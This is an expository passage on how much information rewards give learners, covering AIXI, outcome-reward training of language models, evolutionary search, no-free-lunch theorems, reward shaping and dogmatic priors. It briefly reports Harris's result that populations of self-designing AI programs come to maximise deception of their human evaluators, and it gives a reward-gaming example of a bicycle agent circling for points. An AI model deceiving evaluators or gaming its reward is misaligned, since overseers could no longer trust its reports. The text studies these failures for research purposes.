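An invented vocabulary of 1,000 words shows how much slower learning from rewards alone can be. Each word has one of 1,024 code numbers, chosen at random, so each number contains 10 bits and K(R) is about 10,000 bits. An agent can learn the whole vocabulary from 1,000 examples, and then needs only enough rewards to learn what to do with it. From rewards alone, it has to guess each word's number, which takes about 512 attempts per word, or 512,000 in total. If every reward conveyed a full bit, 10,000 attempts might be enough. Hutter likewise expects the number of cycles to be at least K(R) and often much larger, because few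 early answers are correct.

He presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and assumes that the examples are independent and contain no mistakes. The constant number of bits also depends on the reference machine. If it were a few hundred, a teacher who gives rewards very rarely could still take a long time to convey that many bits.

Hutter thinks learning chess from wins alone is probably too slow to be practical. A beginner loses every game against a strong player, so the reward is always the same and contains no information. He informally describes how AIXI might still learn, provided that an illegal move immediately ends the game with a negative reward. It would soon learn which moves are legal, which covers most of the rules. Next it would learn to recognise lost positions and the positions that lead to them, so it could delay defeat. An agent that can survive 40 moves against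 a master may win a game by luck, or guess that checkmating the opponent is good because being checkmated is bad. Once it knew the complete rules, it could play perfectly.

Much of what AIXI learns this way would come from the opponent's moves rather than the reward. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so each move can carry up to 5 bits, and 40 moves can carry up to 200. The result, a win, draw or loss, carries at most 1.6 bits. Hutter suggests also showing the agent whole games as pairs of positions and moves. These games include many legal and sensible moves but no explanations. The teacher can then present a position, ask for a move and reward a good answer.

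### How much information does a yes-or-no reward contain?

The information in a reward depends on how predictable it is. If an agent's actions succeed with probability p, a yes-or-no reward contains on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This quantity is the entropy of the reward. No learner, however fast its computer, can get more information out of the reward than that. Dividing 1,000 bits by the entropy gives the smallest number of cycles in which an agent could learn 1,000 bits at a constant success rate.

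| Success rate | Bits per yes-or-no reward | Cycles for 1,000 bits | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2,100 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12,400 | 6.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 47 million | 19.9 |

A success with a one-in-a-million chance yields about 20 bits of information, but it happens only once in a million cycles on average. Each failure yields about 0.0000014 bits, because the agent expected to fail. A 99% success rate is no more informative than a 1% rate, since the reward is equally predictable.

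The last column follows a comparison in *bits per sample*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website. A learner that sees the right answer gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had given that answer. The post's example is an untrained language model completing "The sky is" from a vocabulary of about 100,000 items. Seeing the word "blue" gives it about 17 bits. If it learns only that a random guess was wrong, it gains next to nothing and may have to guess tens of thousands of times.

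The success rate usually rises as the agent learns, which shortens the process. On the 20-bit lock, the first attempt yields about 0.00002 bits. At that rate, learning all 20 bits would take about 980,000 attempts. The actual average is 524,288 because each failure rules out a combination and improves the odds of the next attempt.

This calculation explains why Hutter advises teachers to reward approximately the better half of the agent's outputs. A yes-or-no reward then contains the full bit. Suppose the lock gives a reward of 1 whenever an attempt has more correct bits than the one before. The agent starts with 20 zeros and then changes one new bit per attempt, undoing the previous change if it earned no reward. Each reward settles one bit of the password, so 22 attempts are always enough. The reward is still a yes or a no, as on the original lock, but the agent now earns it about half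 the time.

The teacher has to raise the standard as the agent improves, or the reward becomes predictable again. In games, the opponent can do this automatically. In self-play, a program trains against a copy of itself, and *bits per sample* attributes much of the method's historical success to the equally strong opponent, which keeps the success rate near one half. Hutter also recommends starting with simple tasks, or with simpler games that share some features of the real one.

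To reward the better half, the teacher has to be able to judge unfinished or imperfect work, which on the lock requires knowing the password. A score that misjudges such work can lead the agent away from the solution. Rewarding the better half can also weaken the incentive to improve. If the standard always follows the agent's own level, the agent is rewarded about half the time however well it performs. AIXI plans for total reward, so once it understood the rule, it would have little reason to get better.

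### How much do language models learn per episode?

Companies often train language models on mathematics and programming with a yes-or-no reward. The model writes a solution, and a checking program gives it a 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Each attempt, called an episode, can run to many thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) and ends in a single reward.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that training on reward alone provides about one bit per episode. In one of the company's experiments, a model attempted roughly 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards provided about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same estimate, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received about 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million training episodes.

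If the rewards convey as little as this estimate suggests, the change to the model should fit into a small number of parameters. Thinking Machines tested this by leaving the model's 8 billion parameters unchanged and training an add-on with only about 3 million, using a method called LoRA. This worked as well as training the whole model. When models learned from large collections of text instead, small add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind. The reward experiment agrees with the estimate but doesn't test it closely, because 3 million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits.

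One bit per episode is also the maximum, reached only when half the attempts succeed. At a success rate of 1%, the 320,000 attempts would have contained only about 26,000 bits. The training method might not have been able to use even those, because it compares each attempt with the average of the 32 attempts at the same problem and gets no signal when all 32 fail. At a 1% success rate, all 32 would fail on 72% of the problems.

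In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model receives per token during training. He assumes that reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens per episode and that the longest tasks take about a million, so outcome rewards provide less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. He estimates that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, provides about 3 bits per token. He concludes that the change from pre-training to outcome rewards has reduced the information per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

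Ord points out several weaknesses in this comparison. Both figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. Graded rewards for partial success could contain more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value, since success at a task is always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters. His best guess is that outcome rewards can teach narrow skills very well but produce less general improvement than pre-training did.

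The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) objects that some bits are more useful than others. Outcome rewards can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten training steps, which is practically impossible in pre-training. With as many episodes per step as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had, the rewards from ten steps would contain at most 5,120 bits. According to the post, this is enough because nearly all of those bits concern success at the task, while most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to it. The post adds that models improve less when they are trained to imitate their own successful solutions, even though every token then provides a training signal.

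The post is explicitly speculative and assumes that the reward measures exactly what the designer wants. It doesn't dispute the arithmetic. A few thousand bits are enough only because the model could already almost do the task, and the post agrees that nobody could teach a model language from scratch this way. Hutter's theory gives the same answer, because pre-training is a very long history of observations and the rewards have to supply the complexity that remains after it. Pre-training also raises the success rate, so each reward contains more information.

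In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how small that remainder can be. They trained a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, but let the training adjust only 13 numbers (26 bytes). With outcome rewards, the model's score rose from 76% to 91%. When the model learned from written solutions instead, its score reached only 83%. They suggest that a model learning from solutions also has to store irrelevant details, because nothing in a solution marks which parts matter.

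Part of the improvement may have had little to do with mathematics. With a different training set-up, the same untrained model scored 88% on these problems, which leaves much less room for new skill. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Training just 13 numbers raised the average score across six tests from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55%. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed more trained parameters to reach the same score.

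A small update can be slow to find. The password has only 20 bits, but finding it can take half a million attempts. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) separate finding an update from making it small. They first train a large add-on with outcome rewards, which gives the search plenty of room. The resulting model then acts as a teacher for a much smaller add-on, providing a signal for every token. After further compression, the small add-ons kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

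The purpose of the compression is to guarantee performance on new problems. Zhu and colleagues give each possible update its Solomonoff weight. If an update compresses to C bits and the model has trained on m problems, its success rate on new problems is, with 95% confidence, lower than its measured rate by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+3.7}{2m}}$$

provided the measurement uses many attempts per problem. With 10,000 problems and an update of 26 bytes, or 208 bits, the margin is 9 percentage points. With an add-on of 3 million uncompressed 16-bit parameters, the formula gives a margin of more than 4,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

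Their experiments also offer a modern counterpart to Hutter's comparison of examples and rewards. On mathematics problems, small add-ons that learned from the teacher's signal on every token earned about 10% more reward than add-ons that learned directly from outcomes, after the same number of training steps. But the teacher itself had learned from outcomes, so training it still required episodes of that kind.

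Rewarding each step of a solution would also provide more information than rewarding only the outcome. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that learning from outcomes alone multiplies the data needed by roughly the number of steps in an episode if a limited variety of experience covers everything the agent could encounter, a condition called bounded coverability. It also shows that in some other settings, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from step-by-step rewards.

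## What if the fitness function does not point towards better solutions?

A reward can contain a full bit of information in every cycle and still lead a learner away from the solution. The extra running time this causes is easiest to calculate for algorithms that only compare scores and don't predict anything, such as evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm makes altered copies of a candidate solution, scores them with a fitness function and keeps the better ones. Its running time depends far more on the fitness function than on the number of candidates.

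### How long does evolutionary search take?

The simplest evolutionary algorithm, known as the (1+1) EA, keeps one string at a time. It starts with n random bits and repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current string.
2. Flip each bit of the copy with probability 1/n.
3. Replace the original with the copy if the copy's score is no worse.

When n is 100, about 37% of the copies are identical to the original, another 37% differ from it in one bit, and the rest differ in two or more. The table gives the average number of copies the algorithm needs to find the best string under three fitness functions.

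| Fitness function | Copies needed | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of correct bits | about e·n·ln n | 1,250 |
| 1 for the best string, 0 for all others | about 1.58·2^n | 2 × 10^30 |
| Number of wrong bits, except that the best string scores highest | order n^n | 10^200 |

When the score counts correct bits, each improvement is a small step that the algorithm can find by chance. If s of the n bits are still wrong, a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else with probability at least s/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for the next improvement is therefore at most en/s copies. For n = 100, that is about 5 copies when 50 bits are wrong and about 270 when one is. Adding up the waits gives roughly en ln n copies. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses the same probability bound to prove that the running time is of order n log n.

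The 1,250 in the table is only the leading term. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) also calculates the smaller terms, which lower the average to about 1,070, and *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) proves an upper bound of about 1,335. Getting the last bit right takes a quarter of the time. A learner that tested the bits in order, as on the password lock, would need only about 100 evaluations.

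With the second fitness function, which researchers call a needle in a haystack, no copy scores worse than the original until the search is over, so the algorithm accepts every copy and wanders at random. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites a figure of 1.58·2^n evaluations. The factor is 1.58 because only 63% of the evaluations try a different string, and the rest are spent on copies identical to the original. At a billion copies per second, the search would take about 60 trillion years for n = 100.

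The third fitness function is deceptive. Suppose the best string is all ones, but every other string scores higher the more zeros it has. The algorithm then reaches the string of all zeros after about a thousand copies. From then on, it rejects every change except flipping all 100 bits at once, which has a probability of 100^-100, or 10^-200, per copy. Random guessing would need about 10^30 attempts, so following this score takes about 10^170 times as many attempts as ignoring it.

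No fitness function can slow this algorithm more, because, as Doerr explains, every copy has a probability of at least n^-n of being the best string, whatever the current string is. It is easy to limit the slowdown by flipping each bit with probability 1/2 in every second copy. Those copies are then random guesses, so the algorithm needs at most about 2^(n+1) copies on average under any fitness function. When the score counts correct bits, this change makes the search take at most about twice as long.

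Many fitness functions are deceptive only in places. Suppose the score rises with the number of correct bits, drops just before the end and reaches its maximum at the best string. If the algorithm has to change three particular bits at once to get past the drop, it needs about 2.7 million copies for n = 100. In general, a gap of k bits takes on the order of n^k copies. Severe deception can also occur in ordinary problems. Doerr mentions a scheduling task, distributing jobs among machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The (1+1) EA's worst-case running time on this task also grows roughly as n^n.

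Random errors in the score do less harm than systematic deception. Doerr proves that if correct bits never lower the true score, the average running time with random errors is at most C^n for some constant C, even when most evaluations are wrong. The proof shows that from any string, the chance that up to n copies in a row all go the right way is at least about 1 in C^n, so the algorithm needs at most about C^n such attempts. The guarantee is weak because Doerr doesn't determine C, but n^n eventually exceeds C^n for every constant C.

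### Can any algorithm cope with every fitness function?

A cleverer algorithm would seem to be the obvious answer. But Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that all algorithms perform equally well on average if all fitness functions are equally likely. Take a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores and any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂, that never evaluate the same candidate twice. Let d be the list of scores that an algorithm finds in m evaluations. Then

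$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_2)$$

where the sums run over all possible fitness functions f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores found therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

There are four strings of two bits, so if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible fitness functions. Suppose an algorithm tries 00 and finds a score of 1. Of the eight functions that fit this result, four give 01 a score of 1 and four give it a 0, and the same is true of 10 and 11. The algorithm has therefore learned nothing about where to look next. For the same reason, hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring candidate, finds a maximum no faster on average over all possible fitness functions than a method that moves to the worst.

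The theorem counts only evaluations of distinct candidates, and ignores computing time. An algorithm that evaluates the same candidate more than once, as the (1+1) EA does, can therefore be worse than random search in practice.

Almost all the functions in this average are lists of random scores. For strings of 20 bits and scores of 0 or 1, a typical function takes about a million bits to describe, one for each string. A function that counts the bits matching a target can be described with only the 20 bits of the target and a short program.

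The theorem can hold even when some functions are more likely than others. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) cites the exact condition, which is that shuffling a function's scores among the candidates must not change its probability. Shuffling the scores of the function that counts correct bits still leaves one string with the highest score, but similar strings no longer have similar scores. Every algorithm then has to try half of all strings on average to find the best one, as it does with a needle in a haystack.

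Wolpert and Macready agree that nobody faces such a mixture of problems in practice. They conclude that a problem's structure helps only if the algorithm matches it. The deceptive function above has plenty of structure, but hill climbing uses it wrongly. They add that the algorithms also come out equal if one averages over all possible probability distributions of fitness functions, instead of over the functions themselves. But this second average also relies on the disputed assumption that every possibility deserves equal weight.

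They also derive a practical test for whether a fitness function is helping. If 1% of all candidates are good enough, random search has a 95% chance of finding one within 300 evaluations, whatever the fitness function. An algorithm that usually takes longer is poorly matched to its problem. The calculation also shows that a search needs guidance only when acceptable solutions are rare.

### Does a preference for simple functions help?

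Defenders of universal induction reject the theorem's assumption that all sequences of events are equally likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that this assumption "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations". If it were true, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about the colour of tomorrow's sky. Solomonoff's weights instead favour functions with short programs, and one can use them without knowing which kind of structure to expect.

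Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show that the no-free-lunch result for classification (labeling each item correctly) doesn't hold under these weights, so some algorithm does better than chance on average. They call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show how much better that algorithm does.

One method is to choose the simplest rule that fits the labelled examples. Suppose a teacher labels a random share θ of N items, and the true rule has a complexity of K bits. When θ is small, the method mislabels at most a fraction of about 2K/(Nθ) of the remaining items, ignoring some constants. For example, if a rule of 1,000 bits sorts a million pictures and the teacher labels 10% of them, the method mislabels at most about 2% of the rest. No program can carry out this method exactly, because complexity is not computable.

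The examples also have to be representative. Lattimore and Hutter consider the 16 strings of four bits, each labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. Choosing the examples at random would almost certainly prevent this. In a search for the best candidate, however, the algorithm chooses its own examples, and Lattimore and Hutter say only that this case is more complex.

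Everitt and colleagues took up that case five years later. Under Solomonoff's weights, some search algorithms do better than others once the number of candidates is large enough. A needle function with its needle at the first string on the list has a shorter program, and therefore more weight, than one with its needle at a string that has no short description. It therefore makes sense to try strings with short descriptions early.

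The improvement in speed can be very small. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, even an incomputable one, the average number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. This is because all needle functions are fairly simple. Describing one on strings of 100 bits takes a short program plus at most 100 bits for the needle's position, whereas a random function would take more than 10^30 bits. Needle functions therefore keep a fixed share of the total weight however long the strings become, and every algorithm has to try half of the strings on average to find an arbitrary needle.

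If this share is only one in a million, the average over all functions on 100 bits is still at least 6 × 10^23 evaluations. But a few very slow cases can dominate an average, so an algorithm could have this average and still solve all the other functions quickly. Everitt and colleagues see "little need to be too gloomy", because they expect the constants to be very small in practice. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee of speed, but it doesn't show that typical simple functions are hard.

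They conclude that simplicity alone doesn't determine how hard a function is to optimise. The three functions in the first table illustrate this, because all have short programs. A preference for simplicity is enough for prediction, because the learner sees every bit of the sequence whatever it guesses. But in a search, the learner may never see the one observation that matters.

However, deception can be much less harmful to a learner that models the fitness function than to the (1+1) EA. On the deceptive function, about 100 evaluations would be enough for such a learner to notice that the score is the number of zeros. Universal induction would also give some weight to a slightly longer program that counts zeros but gives the highest score to the all-ones string. Testing that string takes one evaluation, so AIXI would probably try it if many cycles remained. This works only because the misleading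 scores have a simple relation to the solution. If the best string were unrelated to them, AIXI would face a needle-in-a-haystack problem too.

### Giving credit for partial success

A designer who can change the fitness function may be able to avoid the problem by giving partial credit, which helps a great deal even when it is coarse. Suppose a 100-bit string is divided into equal blocks, and the score is the number of blocks that are completely correct. A learner can then solve one block at a time by trying every possible pattern for it.

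| Bits per block | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 330 |
| 10 | 5,100 |
| 20 | 2.6 million |
| 50 | 10^15 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^29 |

Learning can provide partial credit even when the environment rewards only complete success. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this in 1987 with a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each of their 1,000 organisms had 20 genes, and only one combination of settings was useful. At the start, a gene had a 25% chance of being fixed at the right setting, a 25% chance of being fixed at the wrong one and a 50% chance of being open. An organism could guess the settings of its open genes up to 1,000 times, and it stopped when it found the useful combination. Its fitness was

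$$1+\frac{19\,g}{1000}$$

where g is the number of guesses it had left. Fitter organisms had more offspring, which inherited the genes but not the settings their parents had learned.

Without learning, only an organism with all 20 genes fixed correctly would have an advantage, but if organisms can learn, one with no wrong genes has higher expected fitness the fewer genes it leaves open.

| Open genes | Expected fitness |
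|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Learning thus let evolution approach the solution gradually instead of having to find it by chance. The wrong settings soon disappeared from the population, and the right ones became more common. Many genes stayed open, because an organism that learns quickly gains little from having one more correct setting at birth.

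The simulation did not reduce the number of guesses, however. In the first generation, 1,000 organisms made up to 1,000 guesses each, or up to a million in total, which is about the number of combinations of 20 settings. The method is useful when a guess within a lifetime takes far fewer resources than a new generation. It also depends on an early success. At the start, about three organisms in 1,000 had no wrong gene. With 40 genes, only about one in 100,000 would have no wrong gene, and that organism would typically have 27 open genes and need more than 100 million guesses.

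In reinforcement learning, shaping means adding rewards for progress, and it can go wrong. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. If each metre of approach earns one point, a circle that takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then back again earns 10 points every lap.

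Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy the following year in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards from one cycle to the next. If the potential is the negative distance to the goal and γ is 1, the bicycle gains 10 points on one half of the circle and loses them on the other.

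The formula works because the extra rewards cancel. Over three cycles, with discounting, they add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of all the states in between cancel. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last state's term shrinks to zero over an unlimited future. In a task that ends, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy under the original reward is still the best.

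Potential-based reward shaping doesn't guarantee faster learning. A misleading potential can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time before it discovers that the total reward is no higher there. The ideal potential of a state is the highest total reward the agent can expect from it, but a designer who could calculate this would already have solved the problem. With this potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent can recognise a mistake without planning ahead.

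Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed ignoring the goal during the search. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual fitness function measures how close the robot gets to the exit, which is deceptive when a dead end lies next to the exit. Their method, novelty search, scores a robot by the average distance between its final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, including some from earlier generations.

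In a difficult maze, novelty search found a way to the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the usual fitness function succeeded in only 3. Once robots have visited a dead end many times, ending there scores little, so they must reach new parts of the maze to keep scoring high. The designers still supplied useful knowledge by choosing to compare robots by their final positions, since an enclosed maze has few clearly different ones. On the 100-bit lock, by contrast, each of the 10^30 strings is as new as any other, so novelty search would be no better than trying them one by one.

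### What if nobody can grade partial success?

All these methods need some measure of progress, whether a score for finished blocks, the remaining guesses, a potential or a meaningful difference between failures. Without one, the learner faces the same problem as with the lock that rewards only the full password, and must try half the candidates on average unless it knows something else about the solution.

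Eighty bits of such knowledge, for instance from examples or related tasks, would leave only about a million of the 2^100 strings. Running many trials in parallel also shortens the wait, though it doesn't reduce the total number of trials. With a thousand identical locks, a thousand-day search takes one day.

Someone who can't grade progress towards the real goal may grade something easier instead. This makes the search faster, but the solution that scores highest may not be the one they wanted.

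### Can fitness fall when programs design their successors?

Under the (1+1) EA, the score can stagnate but never fall, because the algorithm discards any copy that scores lower than the original. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies a population without this safeguard. Each AI program designs its successors and then disappears. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its successors. People control this allocation but not what the programs design.

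Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, a classic result in biology, seems to ensure progress. It implies that, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by the current average. If half the population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 2, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The fitter half has twice as many offspring and makes up two-thirds of the next generation, so the average rises to about 1.67.

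Mutation can cancel this gain, even in biology. A high but narrow fitness peak may lose to a lower, broader one, because most mutated offspring land outside the narrow peak. Harris gives a formula for the simplest case. With ten independent traits, a peak as narrow as a typical mutation has a long-term growth factor of less than 1% of its height. For a peak ten times as broad, the growth factor is about 61% of its height, so the broader peak would win even if it were only half as high.

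A program can design successors that differ from it far more than mutated offspring differ from their parents. In Harris's model, the possible programs form a tree with no way back to an earlier design. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise and can fall to zero. The simplest example is a single line of descent in which each program designs one slightly worse successor, so selection has no alternatives to act on.

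Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two conditions:

- Fitness has an upper limit.
- Every program has at least some fixed probability η of leaving a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further locked copies.

Locking restores the safeguard of the (1+1) EA. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 1, each new design is half as fit as the one before, and η is 10%. Locked copies of the first program make up 10% of the population after one generation, 18% after two, 45% after three, 80% after four and 93% after five. The later designs lose computing power so quickly that the first program takes over again.

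Average fitness can oscillate forever under the weaker condition that every program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor that is no worse, because an equally fit successor may go on to design bad ones. If fitness has no upper limit, locking isn't enough either. A new program can be so fit that its descendants far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and most of those descendants may be useless. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time, but a large share of the population can have a fitness of zero at any moment.

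Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that fitter programs are more useful. Harris shows that if deceiving their human evaluators adds to programs' fitness independently of real ability, the population comes to maximise both deception and real ability. The model also leaves out communication between programs and any reaction to what people do.

The theorem doesn't determine how long convergence takes, which matters when the best program is a needle in a haystack. Suppose all programs have a fitness of 1 except one with a fitness of 2, and reaching that program takes 100 design choices that each go the right way half the time. In the model, its share of the population is about 10^-30 after 100 generations. It then doubles relative to the rest every generation and takes over after roughly another hundred. But Harris calculates with exact proportions, so even a share of 10^-30 counts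 as present. In a real population of a million programs, such a lineage would almost certainly never appear.

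## Can an agent with unlimited computing power still settle on the wrong behaviour?

With unlimited computing power, AIXI could compare all its possible plans exactly, but it would still know only what it had observed and aim only at the number it receives as its reward. It could therefore make lasting mistakes that more computing power wouldn't correct. Its initial beliefs may keep it from ever trying the better action. The reward may also lead it to something the designer doesn't want, and even an agent that tries to work out what the designer wants may be unable to tell which rewards are wrong.

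### A reference machine that stops AIXI from exploring

Suppose AIXI can press either of two buttons. The left one always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right one always gives 1. AIXI would normally try both if it had many cycles left. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that on some reference machines it presses the left button forever.

On such a machine, a very short program describes a world in which the left button works as usual, but pressing the right one even once ends all reward for good. Suppose this trap has 99.9% of the total weight and AIXI's usual mixture of environments has the remaining 0.1%. The right button then has an expected reward of at most about 0.001 per cycle, even if it gives a reward of 1 in every environment in the usual mixture. The left button gives 0.1, so AIXI presses it.

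No later observation changes this, because the trap and the usual mixture make identical predictions as long as AIXI presses the left button, so their shares of the weight stay the same. AIXI could learn that there is no trap only by pressing the right button.

The construction works for any policy π that a program can compute. Write ξ for AIXI's usual mixture and ν for a world that behaves like ξ until the agent departs from π, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter combine the two as

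$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. The new mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal. The share of ν is 1/(1+ε) and the share of ξ is ε/(1+ε). If the highest possible reward is 1, departing from π is therefore worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. AIXI follows π for as long as π is worth more than ε under the usual mixture. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

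For prediction, the invariance theorem makes a bad choice of machine fairly harmless. With ε = 0.001, the usual machine's interpreter on the dogmatic machine is about 10 bits long, which raises the limit on universal induction's total squared error by about 7. But the same 10-bit difference between machines can make AIXI choose the wrong button forever, because its actions determine what it sees. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

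In one example, AIXI receives a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, but its dogmatic prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right. It earns 1/3 per cycle on average, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2. An agent that plans only one cycle ahead avoids this policy because it ignores the threat of losing all later rewards.

Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which AIXI has no preferences. If the agent's lifetime is m cycles, this machine uses the first m bits of every program, one for each cycle, to scramble the agent's actions. When a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps the left and right buttons. All sequences of m bits are equally likely, so both buttons have the same expected reward in every cycle. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is easy to recognise as odd because it has no programs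 of m bits or fewer.

Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and looking for a stable long-run distribution of machines. No such distribution exists. One could instead accept only machines with short interpreters to and from a standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. Even this rule might admit a dogmatic machine, because both interpreters can be fairly short if the policy is as simple as always pressing left. An ordinary programming language seems unlikely to be dogmatic by accident, but universality alone does not rule it out.

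### What remains of the optimality theorems?

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property when the class contains all computable environments. For example, any rival to the policy of always pressing left must at some point do something else. Some environment in the class gives a reward of 1 from then on if the agent presses left at that point, and 0 from then on if it doesn't. The rival does worse in this environment, so it can't be better in the Pareto sense.

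Another theorem is that AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It is a policy's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI maximises this average by definition if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. Otherwise, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible with a suitable choice of the measure's reference machine. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence.

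On every machine, AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own behaviour still converges to the true value. In the example, it correctly learns that the left button gives a reward of 0.1. In some restricted classes of environments, its behaviour also converges to optimal behaviour. The main class consists of environments with a finite number of states in which no mistake is permanent, provided that the agent's horizon keeps growing.

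### Can a learning phase or forced exploration help?

A teacher could control the agent at first and make it press both buttons. One press of the right button would refute the trap, because AIXI would receive a reward that is impossible in that world.

But another program might describe a world in which both buttons work normally for 10,000 cycles and the trap starts only afterwards. On an unlucky machine, this program could have most of the weight, and a learning phase of 10,000 cycles would not reduce its share, because such a phase removes only beliefs that lead to false predictions while it lasts. A learning phase can correct a moderately bad prior, but the designer still needs some reason to think that the prior isn't worse than that.

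Forcing the agent to explore throughout its life removes the dependence on the reference machine. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent, BayesExp, in his 2013 doctoral thesis. On average over time, its expected reward converges to the best possible in every computable environment. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Whether an agent should try an experiment that might destroy it depends on how likely that outcome is. The agent needs a good prior to judge this, and forced exploration was supposed to make a good prior unnecessary.

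### Which kinds of asymptotic optimality are possible?

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent's long-run behaviour. Let V* be the highest discounted reward any policy could collect from cycle t onwards, and V^π the discounted reward the agent's own policy π will collect, both scaled from 0 to 1.

$$\text{strong: }\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^*_t-V^\pi_t\big)=0\qquad\qquad\text{weak: }\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(V^*_t-V^\pi_t\big)=0$$

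The strong standard requires the agent's behaviour to become optimal, while the weak standard allows it to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time it spends making them shrinks to zero.

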